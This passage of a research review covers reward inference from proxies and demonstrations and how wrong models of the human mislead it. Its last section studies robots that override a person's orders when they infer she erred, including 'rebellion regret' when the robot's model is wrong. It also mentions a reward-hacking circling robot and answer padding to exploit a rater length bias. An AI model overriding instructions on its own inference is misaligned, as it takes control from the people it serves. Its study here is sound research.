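*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses the missing feature more directly. A person watches the robot and describes what is wrong, for example by saying it shouldn't spill coffee on her laptop. A language model checks whether the current features cover her complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code that computes it. The model then broadens features that are too specific, perhaps from laptops to all electronics, and drops irrelevant ones. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations, as before.

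The researchers tested this system, FLEX, in two small grid worlds. One was a kitchen, and the other was a version of Lavaland with lava, a swamp and a harmless meadow. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

| Method | Feature missing | Feature too specific | Irrelevant feature present | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
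| Starts with an exhaustive list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model for a new list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Adding a feature was enough when a missing feature was the only fault, but not when the robot needed to apply the lesson to similar hazards. Starting with an exhaustive list worked fairly well for a missing feature, but such a list was easy to write because these worlds held only a few kinds of object or terrain. The researchers also told twelve people which preference to teach a simulated arm and had them correct it with typed comments. The participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for understanding what they meant and for avoiding unintended consequences.

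These results show that a language model can usefully extend a hypothesis space when a person points out a fault. But the method has gaps that matter for Bayesian inference. The language model supplies a single list of features instead of a probability for each possible list, so if it wrongly treats the existing features as sufficient, the agent assigns no probability to a feature being missing. The researchers say that the system works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. It also needs descriptions of the objects around the robot, which a camera that measures only brightness can't provide. And the person has to notice the fault first. In Lavaland, the designer would have to see the robot enter the lava, or remember lava herself, before she could tell the robot to avoid it.

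## Which wrong assumptions about the designer mislead the agent most?

An agent can also make wrong assumptions about the training environment, the choice set, the planner, or whether the designer was trying to teach it something. Studies of these assumptions measure harm in different ways, so their results don't give a strict ranking. In each of the worst cases, the agent believes the designer considered and rejected an option that she never had or never noticed.

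Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations. The same formula covers proxies, so the errors should work the same way there, but their size may differ.

### A map the designer never tested

Suppose an agent believes its designer tested on a map with a shortcut across lava, and that the time saved is worth +1. Her map actually had no lava. She could write a proxy reward that ignores lava or one that penalizes it, and she wrote the one that ignores it. The agent considers two candidate reward functions with equal priors and assumes β = 1.

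| Candidate true reward | Value of crossing the lava | Value of going around | Probability that she writes the lava-ignoring proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava costs nothing | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Lava costs 10 | −9 | 0 | 0.012% |

The agent infers odds of about 5,900 to 1 that lava carries no penalty. The odds should have stayed even, because both proxies lead to the same behaviour on the map the designer really used, so she would write either one with probability one half whatever she thinks of lava.

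The agent's confidence comes from the large loss she would have seen if she had tested on the map it imagines. It isn't overrating her skill, since β is only 1. So the more harmful the forgotten hazard, the surer the agent becomes that it is harmless. If the second candidate gave lava a penalty of 20, the odds would be about 130 million to 1. Worst-case planning gives little protection, because even at 5,900 to 1, a sample of fifty rewards from the posterior would include the candidate that penalizes lava less than 1% of the time.

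The opposite mistake does less damage. Suppose the designer did test on lava and wrote the proxy that avoids it, but the agent thinks her map had none. The odds that lava is costly should be 3.7 to 1, but the agent leaves them even. A worst-case planner avoids lava at either odds. An agent that doesn't know what its designer tested is therefore safer assuming she tested too little. Even slight doubt helps. If the agent in the first case had allowed a 10% chance that the map was free of lava, its odds would have been 14 to 1.

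The Lavaland experiment doesn't measure this error, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their agent the correct training map. Ratner and colleagues removed much of the guesswork, since each of their reward functions came with a known environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that looks for environments where the current proxy leads to high regret, then asks the designer for a reward function that suits those environments. Robotics experts confirmed that the environments it found caused undesirable behaviour. But the software draws environments from a supplied distribution, so it won't propose one with lava if the distribution has none.

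An agent with the right map can still be wrong about what the designer knew. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has closed. An agent that assumes she knew it was closed may conclude that she wanted a walk. A designer who overlooked a lava shortcut on her test map would mislead an IRD agent in the same way.

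*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) suggests that false beliefs don't always spoil reward inference. It models a person who compares two unfinished routes by adding the reward so far to the value she expects from the rest of each route. In a simulation, the method recovered the same reward from a person who believed the robot could move through walls and from one who didn't. But it learned from many comparisons, and a single proxy probably contains too little information to separate what a designer wants from what she believes.

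### Options the designer never had

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper, fuller one. An agent that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

A reward designer can be in the same position. Suppose her software offers only two preset proxies. On the training map, one takes the robot across three lava cells and the other across four. She dislikes lava, so she picks the first. The agent assumes β = 1 and considers two candidate reward functions, one that assigns −1 to each lava cell and one that assigns +1. Its conclusion depends on which presets it thinks she could choose from.

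| Lava cells crossed under the presets the agent assumes | Agent's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Three or four (correct) | 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes lava |
| None, three or four | 5.7 to 1 that she likes lava |
| None or three | 20 to 1 that she likes lava |

Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by whether the person had access to the best option and by how the choice set the agent assumes differs from her actual one. They exclude cases where she picks something outside the assumed set, since the agent could then tell that the set was wrong.

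The experiments covered five types of error in four simulated grid worlds with lava, a goal and a penalty for every step. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in her choice set. The agent then inferred the reward twice, once with her real set and once with a wrong one. Regret here is the true reward the agent lost by using the wrong set, so it is negative when the wrong set helped.

| Did the person have the best option? | The agent's choice set | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
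|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some of her options | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she lacked | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Yes | Omits some and adds others | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she lacked | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| No | Omits some and adds others | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The mean regrets for the first two types cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and each set is equally likely to be the one she has, with the other being the one the agent assumes. Swapping the sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero across many agents, though any one agent can still do badly.

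The last type is the severe one, because the person's choice can be the worst in the agent's set. In one example, she has only two routes, both poor, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The agent's set contains her route along with shorter ones that cross less lava, so it infers that she likes both lava and long routes, when she dislikes both. Such failures seem to be rare but very large. The highest regret in 24 runs was 24.7, and that run accounts for half of the mean regret.

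Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the agent a large choice set when in doubt. This helps somewhat in the presets example, where including the preset that crosses four cells lowers the odds favoring the wrong conclusion from 20 to 5.7, but the agent still concludes that she likes lava. Another of their tests also shows the limits of this advice. They simulated a person who considers only routes that end at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean "end", but the agent's set also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This small difference led to a regret of 0.666.

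All of these tests used simulated demonstrations. Mindermann and colleagues worked with reward functions, and had the agent supply the choice set so that it was known. In their example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picked one. The agent then asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her answer reveals a preference about overnight flights that her original proxy could not. In simulations, asking about small sets of randomly chosen reward functions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions. But the simulated designer answered exactly as the agent's formula assumed, so these results don't show what would happen if the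 designer model were wrong.

### Was she trying to teach?

People may act differently when they know someone is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she just pursues her objective, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that reveal it. Suppose a robot knows it may walk on pavement but has to learn whether it may walk on grass. If the person doesn't mind grass, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that this is allowed.

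If the robot sees someone take the pavement and assumes she is literal, its probability that grass is forbidden rises from 50% to 67%. If it assumes she is pedagogic, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. But a literal person who doesn't mind grass takes the pavement half the time, and a robot that assumed she was pedagogic would then be certain that grass is forbidden when it isn't.

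Milli and Dragan prove that treating a literal person as a teacher never gives a better result than treating a teacher as literal, whatever the task. Their proof compares both mistakes with a literal person paired with a robot that correctly treats her as literal. A teacher does at least as well with that robot as a literal person does, because she adapts her actions to it. A literal person can't do better with a robot that expects a teacher, because the first robot already responds to her in the best way.

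They then tested the idea on demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid towards a goal, and each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration and then act in a different grid. The robot that expected teachers did significantly worse with the first group than the robot that expected literal people did with the second.

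The robot that expected teachers also did slightly worse with people who really were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that people taught in different ways. The pedagogic model was a better description than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teachers fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. They say this explains only part of the gap, because at 90% the robot that expected teachers would still have been ahead.

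Milli and Dragan studied demonstrations, but the distinction between literal and teaching humans also matters for proxies. A designer who knows that the agent will reason about her proxy might add a lava penalty as a warning, even though her map has no lava. The penalty changes no behaviour on that map, so an IRD agent learns nothing from it. This is like treating a teacher as literal, which is the less harmful mistake in their ranking, but the agent still misses the warning.

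### Better predictions can come with worse values

Choosing the designer model that best predicts what people do may not prevent these errors. Milli and Dragan gave a mixed model to the robot that expected teachers. This model predicted the teachers far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve.

They also construct a case in which the better predictor is worse at inference. People want either A or B and make one of three choices. The first reveals A, the third reveals B, and the second is ambiguous. The better predictor assigns the observed choices four times the probability that the other model does, but it assigns the people's true wants a probability of only 12.5%, against 15% for the other. This is less worrying than it looks, since the better predictor matches the observed behaviour exactly and loses only because the prior treats A and B as equally common when twice as many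 of the observations come from people who want B. The other model's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. With an accurate prior, the better predictor would also be better at inference.

Steinhardt and Evans give a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on a bad prior. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but small errors about how the work serves that goal may bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing by accuracy would then favour the model that is wrong about what she wants. The mistake would show only if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the model would predict that she would carry on with the boring work.

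Richer data may not expose a wrong assumption about the designer. It can help, since the way a person studies usually shows what she is studying for, but models that capture an underlying mechanism don't always predict better. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, but language models that treated text as a plain sequence predicted the next word better than models built on trees. This shows that the same problem could arise with rewards, though not how often it does.

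In a simulation, Steinhardt and Evans show how a common human bias, procrastination, can mislead an agent. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Waiting brings only a tiny penalty, but a rational person would still do the task on the first day or never. The agent's model allows for random mistakes but not for procrastination. After six days of waiting, the agent is very confident that finishing is worth less to Alice than the effort it takes. When she finishes on the last day, the agent attributes all her behavior to noise and returns roughly to its original estimate. An agent whose model includes hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs, never becomes confident that she doesn't care. An agent could likewise take a designer's delay in working out a penalty for grass as a sign that the designer doesn't care about grass.

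More data won't always reveal a bias. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm. A model in which Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly across a huge range of situations. An agent can't conclude from his choices alone that he doesn't value it; it also needs some assumption about addiction.

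These examples concern behaviour, but there is also evidence of systematic bias in how experts write reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing reward functions and found that they typically judged how good each action was in each state, although a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time. Suppose a designer gives +1 for reaching the target, which ends the run, and +0.1 for each step on dirt because dirt is fine. A robot can earn more by circling on the dirt. If an IRD agent assumes that she foresaw this, it will infer that she wants the robot to circle. Suppose one candidate reward function values reaching the target at 1 and circling at 0, the other reverses these values, and she could have written a proxy for either behaviour. At β = 5, the odds are 148 to 1 in favour of circling.

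Booth and colleagues also found that experts fit their reward functions too closely to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. An IRD agent that assumes a different planner would then infer the designer's wishes from behaviour she never saw.

An agent could assume less about the designer's biases, but it would also learn less. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the agent knows only that a person's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. In general, the agent can learn which action she prefers in each state but nothing about how she ranks the others. It would therefore have no guidance when her preferred action isn't available.

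## Do small errors in the human model cause small errors in the inferred reward?

Many of the mistakes in the previous section were large, such as crediting a designer with a map she never saw. Researchers disagree about whether a model of people that avoided such mistakes and was nearly right would be enough to infer rewards accurately. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argue that a very slight error in the model can lead to a very wrong reward. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan argue that this happens mainly in contrived cases, and that inferred rewards improve as the model does. Both groups support their view with theorems, which are compatible because the groups measure error differently.

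Both groups study IRL, so their agents learn from behaviour and not from a proxy reward.

### What each model of behaviour tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of behaviour as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The person follows one such function, g, while the agent assumes another, f. They suppose that the agent has seen enough behaviour to know the person's policy exactly, and that it settles on a reward which would produce this policy under f. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

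- Whenever f turns one reward into the same policy that g makes from another, the two rewards are equivalent.
- An agent that assumes f also finds an equivalent reward when f is correct.
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the agent never sees behaviour it considers impossible.
- f and g are different.

The two rewards are equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate work out which errors the three most common human models tolerate under each definition.

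| Model the agent assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality: the person always takes a best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

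The maximum causal entropy model assumes that a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus favours actions that leave many options open, so the most likely action isn't always the best one.

The Boltzmann model can account for a lot of random error, but not for a habit that makes a worse action the most common one. For example, on most days a procrastinator is more likely to wait than to start, even when starting would be better.

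A wrong β does no harm here because the agent knows the person's exact probabilities and can compensate by rescaling the reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the earlier examples, a wrong β made agents falsely confident because they had only a single proxy. They didn't know the probabilities, so β determined how much they inferred from one choice.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, or wrong transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action leads to each state. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate required exact equivalence. They supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking, but they needed a way to measure "nearly" before they could check this.

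### Measuring the distance between rewards

Euclidean distance between two lists of reward values, the obvious measure of how much they differ, can be badly misleading. Multiplying a reward by 100 makes it distant from the original without changing which policies are better. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for dirt are close together but lead to opposite behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a measure called the STARC distance. It ignores three kinds of change that never affect the ranking of policies:

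- Potential shaping, which pays the agent for entering a state and takes the payment back, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves.
- Redistribution among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average reward for the action stays the same.
- Multiplication by a positive number.

The distance calculation first replaces each reward with the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution. It then scales both results to length one and takes half the Euclidean distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards, whose scaled lists are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart.

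The most an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of this distance. A large distance therefore always means that some change of policy would look like an improvement but do real harm.

### How a slight error can reverse the answer

Using this measure, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 1 when people deviate slightly from it. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

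For example, suppose a person values a dirt route 0.02 more than a grass route and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. She takes the dirt route 50.5% of the time. If she preferred the grass route by the same amount, she would take the dirt route 49.5% of the time. So a habit that shifts her choices toward grass by one percentage point would make the agent infer the opposite preference, at a distance of 1 from her true one.

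We can't conclude from her behaviour that she hardly cares and that the mistake therefore does her little harm, because her behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. A careless person with β = 0.01 who values the dirt route 2 units more than the grass would make exactly the same choices.

Ruling out very small rewards doesn't avoid the theorem either, because a reward can include large shaping terms that cancel out over a whole route and leave a difference of only 0.02 between the routes. Setting a minimum on that difference would help. If the agent knew that β was 1 and that the routes differed in value by at least 1, the model would predict that she takes her preferred route at least 73% of the time. Her behaviour would have to differ from that prediction by at least 23 percentage points before the agent favoured the wrong route. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting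 the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

They also prove that an agent with a wrong discount rate can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the rate. Suppose a person can go straight to a target, which is worth 0, or pass through a charging point. She discounts by 0.90 per step, the agent assumes 0.95, and her choices indicate that the detour is worth +1 to her. The agent looks for a reward a for reaching the charging point and a reward b for leaving it such that a + 0.95b = 1.

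| Reward for reaching the point | Reward for leaving it | Detour at 0.95 | Detour at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −94 | 100 | 1 | −4 |

Both candidates fit her behaviour perfectly, but at her own discount rate the direct route is optimal under the second one. This reversal requires a reward for leaving above 20, or above 1,000 if the agent had assumed a discount rate of 0.901. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can therefore cause the reversal only if the compensating rewards can be arbitrarily large. An agent that considered very large rewards implausible would be much less vulnerable to such errors.

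The same thing happens with transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a move to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. One reward gives 3 for landing directly right, −3 for landing directly left and 0 for everything else. Another gives −3 for directly right, 3 for directly left, 3 for a diagonal step to the right and −3 for a diagonal step to the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for a move to the right and −1 for a move to the left. An agent that watches someone on this grid therefore can't tell which reward she has, even though the two rewards favor opposite directions on a grid without slipping.

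Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification, and that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. Their theorems support the claim about guarantees but don't show how often large errors occur, since a single pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail their definition of robustness.

### When a better model gives a better reward

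Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case. They show that if actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers when her reward parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. But if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny range. If that range is near 1 and she picks a number in it, the agent concludes that θ is near 1, although it is near 0.

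Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data are. If the window is a trillionth as wide as the range, she picks a number in it less than once in 1,000 tries, which supports their view. The dataset counts as "likely" in their theorem only because no other single number is more probable.

For their positive result, they assume that the probability of any action is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if one plots the logarithm of the probability against the parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. It can't have two peaks or a flat stretch. They then prove that

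expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

where the divergence covers only the states the person visits, under her true reward. With unlimited data the proof is short. The agent picks the parameters whose predictions have the smallest divergence from her behaviour. Because of the assumption, the divergence rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance as one moves away from that choice. At the true parameters it equals the error of the model, so the true parameters can't be far away.

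The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. A later paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), finds a similar rate for a different problem. Given suitable settings, the bias from an agent's inaccurate beliefs about hidden states scales with the square root of the error in those beliefs.

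Log-concavity can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best only when the parameter is below 4 or above 6. An agent that sees someone go up then has two separate ranges of values that could explain the move. Skalse and Abate call the log-concavity assumption opaque, and object that Hong and colleagues also assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have.

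Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be too weak to use. Hong and colleagues derive upper bounds on the divergence when a person has false beliefs about transition probabilities or discounts the future too heavily. Their grid worlds have five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98. With those values, the bound for false beliefs is 75,000 times the error in the probabilities, or 750 for an error of 0.01. Even a model that treats all five actions as equally likely has a divergence of only 1.6 from a person who always takes the same one. The experiments are therefore a stronger reason for optimism than these bounds.

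### The experiments

In the eight-by-four grid worlds, a simulated person could reach a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava was worth nothing and trapped anyone who entered it, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The agent had to infer the goal's value from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they took dangerous routes to the goal. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. Under both biases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

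Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The agent inferred the pad's position from each of ten datasets of 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged the effect of their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly.

The researchers then collected flights from ten members of AI research groups at Berkeley and trained a policy to imitate them. These pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The agent modeled them as a mixture of the imitation policy and a near-optimal pilot. As the imitation policy's share rose, the error in the inferred reward fell, and the researchers saw no sign of a small model error causing a terrible inferred reward.

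This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The mixture moves straight towards the correct model and becomes exactly right at 100%, whereas a real researcher's improved model could still be wrong in some other way. Every experiment also had only one unknown number in the reward, so large rewards could not cancel each other out as they do in the charging example. Earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues, which covered more biases from psychology, had similar results. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that wrong models sometimes caused large reward errors in those experiments, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

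### One mistake measured in two ways

The choice between dirt and grass shows how both groups can be right. The true difference in value is +0.02, a habit shifts the person's choices by one percentage point, and the agent infers −0.02. The divergence is about 0.0002 and c is about 0.25, so the bound from Hong and colleagues allows a squared error of 0.0016. The actual error is 0.04, whose square is 0.0016, so their theorem holds. The error is tiny by that measure but as large as possible by the STARC distance.

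| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Every reward in the set | The average over datasets, for one true reward |
| Distance between policies | Euclidean or similar, over all states | KL divergence, over the states the person visits |
| Distance between rewards | Disagreement about the ranking of policies, whatever the size of the rewards | Squared difference in parameters |
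| Can several rewards fit equally well? | Yes | No |

The measure that matters depends on what the agent does next. If it only chooses between these two routes, the mistake loses 0.02 in reward. But if 0.02 is the person's preference for dirt over grass on each cell, and the agent later crosses a field 1,000 cells wide, the mistake loses 20. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and measure error in the parameters because some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards, so they can't bound the loss in performance without knowing the new environment. Yet people usually infer a reward, instead of copying behaviour, so that they can use it in a new environment.

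In the original environment, many of these errors do no harm. An agent that both assumes and plans with a discount rate of 0.95 will take the charging detour under either candidate reward, as the person does. The two candidates lead to different behaviour only when the agent plans with another discount rate or in another environment.

Letting the agent observe behaviour in several environments reduces this problem. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study an agent that chooses the transition probabilities under which an expert demonstrates a task. The agent cycles through all the available options, then picks the one that would add most information about the parts of the reward that still matter and that it knows least about. They prove that the worst loss across the available options shrinks roughly in proportion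 to 1/n after n rounds. If the agent's model of the expert is wrong, for example because it assumes the wrong β, an extra loss remains, proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

This guarantee is more useful than a bound on parameter error because it concerns what the agent does with the reward. It requires that the reward be bounded and linear in known features, and that the agent know the transition probabilities. These conditions exclude much of what the negative theorems depend on. The extra loss could still be large for experts who are far from optimal, as the pilots in Lunar Lander were.

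### Preference models in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same issue when they train on comparisons between answers. Most assume the Bradley–Terry model, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states as

P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1. When it is wrong, training aims for the reward that fits best within the wrong model, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out.

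A small error in this model can also have a larger effect when developers optimise the reward. Suppose raters have a slight bias towards long answers, and each extra 100 words adds 0.05 to the inferred reward. If the answers in the training data differ by at most 200 words, raters would choose the longer of two equally good answers no more than 52.5% of the time. But a language model that learned to write 4,000 extra words would gain 2 points if the reward kept rising at the same rate, enough to outweigh a real quality difference of 1 point.

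The effect may also depend on the training method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of answers, then train the language model to maximise that reward. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model on the comparisons directly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that a small error in the preference model causes a loss at least proportional to the error in DPO, but at most proportional to its square in RLHF. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.08 would cause a loss of at least 0.08 in DPO and at most about 0.006 in RLHF. The result assumes that the reward model is large enough to absorb the error. This is a strong assumption, because a reward model of any size gives each answer a single score and so can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

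### From demonstrations to designed rewards

These results apply only partly to an agent that learns from a proxy reward. The closest link is the IRD shortcut that treats a proxy as β demonstrations. The logarithm of its likelihood, plotted against the candidate weights, never has two separate peaks. How sharply the curve bends in the direction of a given feature depends on how much that feature varies among the trajectories possible on the training map. The amounts of dirt and grass vary, so the curve bends in those directions, and a bound like the one from Hong and colleagues could apply to their weights. Lava never appears on the map, so the curve is flat in that direction, c is zero, and the bound does not limit the error in lava's weight.

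Skalse and Abate's 2023 framework leads to the same conclusion. In it, a function f maps a reward to any kind of data, which could include the probabilities that a designer writes different proxy rewards. If the training map has no lava, even an agent with a perfect designer model can't guarantee that it will rank policies correctly on a map that has some.

The optimistic results are also weaker evidence about a single proxy because they describe averages over many observations. In Lunar Lander, the agent had 10,000 observations, so one odd move hardly mattered. A designer who writes one reward function gives the agent only one decision to learn from, so an unusual mistake affects all the agent's evidence. Asking her for proxies on several quite different maps would address both problems by giving the agent more decisions and leaving fewer features untested. Villin and colleagues' results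 suggest choosing those maps for what they would reveal, but their proofs cover demonstrations, and no one appears to have extended them to reward functions that people write.

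## When does inferring intent lead an agent to override instructions?

A designer who sees her agent heading for the grass can tell it to stay off. This only works if the agent obeys, but an agent that infers what she wants may conclude that her order was a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when such an agent does better by disobeying, and what happens when its model of the person is wrong.

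### A robot that may disobey

In their model, a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. In each round, the person orders the robot to take one of several possible actions. She follows the Boltzmann model, so some of her orders are mistakes. The robot estimates the weights of her reward from all her orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that scores best under that estimate, whether or not she ordered it. Actions don't affect later rounds, which keeps the analysis simple.

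Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot carries out the person's order, and the autonomy advantage as the expected reward of the robot's action minus that of the action the person ordered. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0.

They prove that the autonomy advantage is never negative if the robot's model is correct and it plans with the posterior mean, the average of the candidate weights by posterior probability. Because the reward is linear, the action that scores best under those average weights also has the highest expected reward given what the robot knows. The ordered action is always one of its options, so it chooses something else only when it expects to do better. This guarantee holds on average over all the people and mistakes that the model allows for, so with one particular person the robot may still do worse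 than if it had obeyed.

The robot also can't gain anything without disobeying, because whenever it obeys, it gets the same reward as a robot that always obeys. Suppose a person values a dirt route one unit of reward more than a grass route, and her β is 1. She orders the dirt route 73% of the time, so a robot that always obeys loses 0.27 per round on average. A robot that has seen enough orders to know her preference always takes the dirt route. Its obedience has fallen to 73% and its autonomy advantage has risen to 0.27.

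If her β were 0.5, she would order the dirt route only 62% of the time, and the eventual advantage would be 0.38. The robot therefore has more to gain when the person is less reliable, but it also learns more slowly from her. Milli and colleagues found both effects in simulations. If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys her.

### An order that no reward can explain

A robot that plans this way can carry out an order only if some candidate reward makes the ordered action best. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose features are [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. For instance, a climate controller could lower the temperature and humidity by one step each, leave both alone, or raise both by one step. The value of each action depends only on the sum of the two feature weights.

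| Sum of the weights | Lower both | Leave both | Raise both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving both alone is never strictly best. If the sum is nonzero, one of the other two actions is better, and if it is zero, all three tie. A comfortable person would dislike a change in either direction, but no linear reward over these features can represent that preference.

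A robot that breaks ties in favour of the order will take the middle action if the person's first order is to leave both alone, because the best-fitting sum is then zero. Milli and colleagues' claim that the robot will never follow such an order is therefore slightly too strong. A single order in one direction breaks the tie. Suppose she orders the controller to raise both on one cold morning, then orders it to leave both alone 99 times. At β = 1, the best-fitting sum is 0.015, which is still positive, so the controller raises the temperature and humidity all 100 times. It infers from her 99 orders that she hardly cares, when she wants it to stop.

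Under the Boltzmann rule, she would order the middle action at most a third of the time, whatever the weights. If she orders it 99 times in 100, that should cast doubt on the model, but the controller only searches for the weights that fit best.

The robot that measures only brightness has the same difficulty with any terrain in the middle of its scale. If gold has a brightness of 0.5, the robot will go to soil or sand no matter how often its designer orders it onto the gold, unless it values soil and sand exactly equally.

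### Missing features and extra features

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models of a person's reward had too few or too many features. Each round offered ten actions, and the person's reward normally depended on ten features. The researchers drew her weights and the features of each action at random. The robot estimated her weights by maximum likelihood, without a prior, choosing the weights that made her orders so far most probable.

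A robot whose model was missing features was less obedient than one with the right features. Its autonomy advantage could also be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues call this loss "rebellion regret".

The drop in obedience is easier to understand in the extreme case where a robot choosing among ten actions measures only one feature. The best action is then always the one with the most or least of that feature, depending on the sign of the weight, so the robot will refuse orders to take any of the other eight. With ten features, ten randomly drawn actions can each be best under some set of weights, so the robot can find weights that explain any single order.

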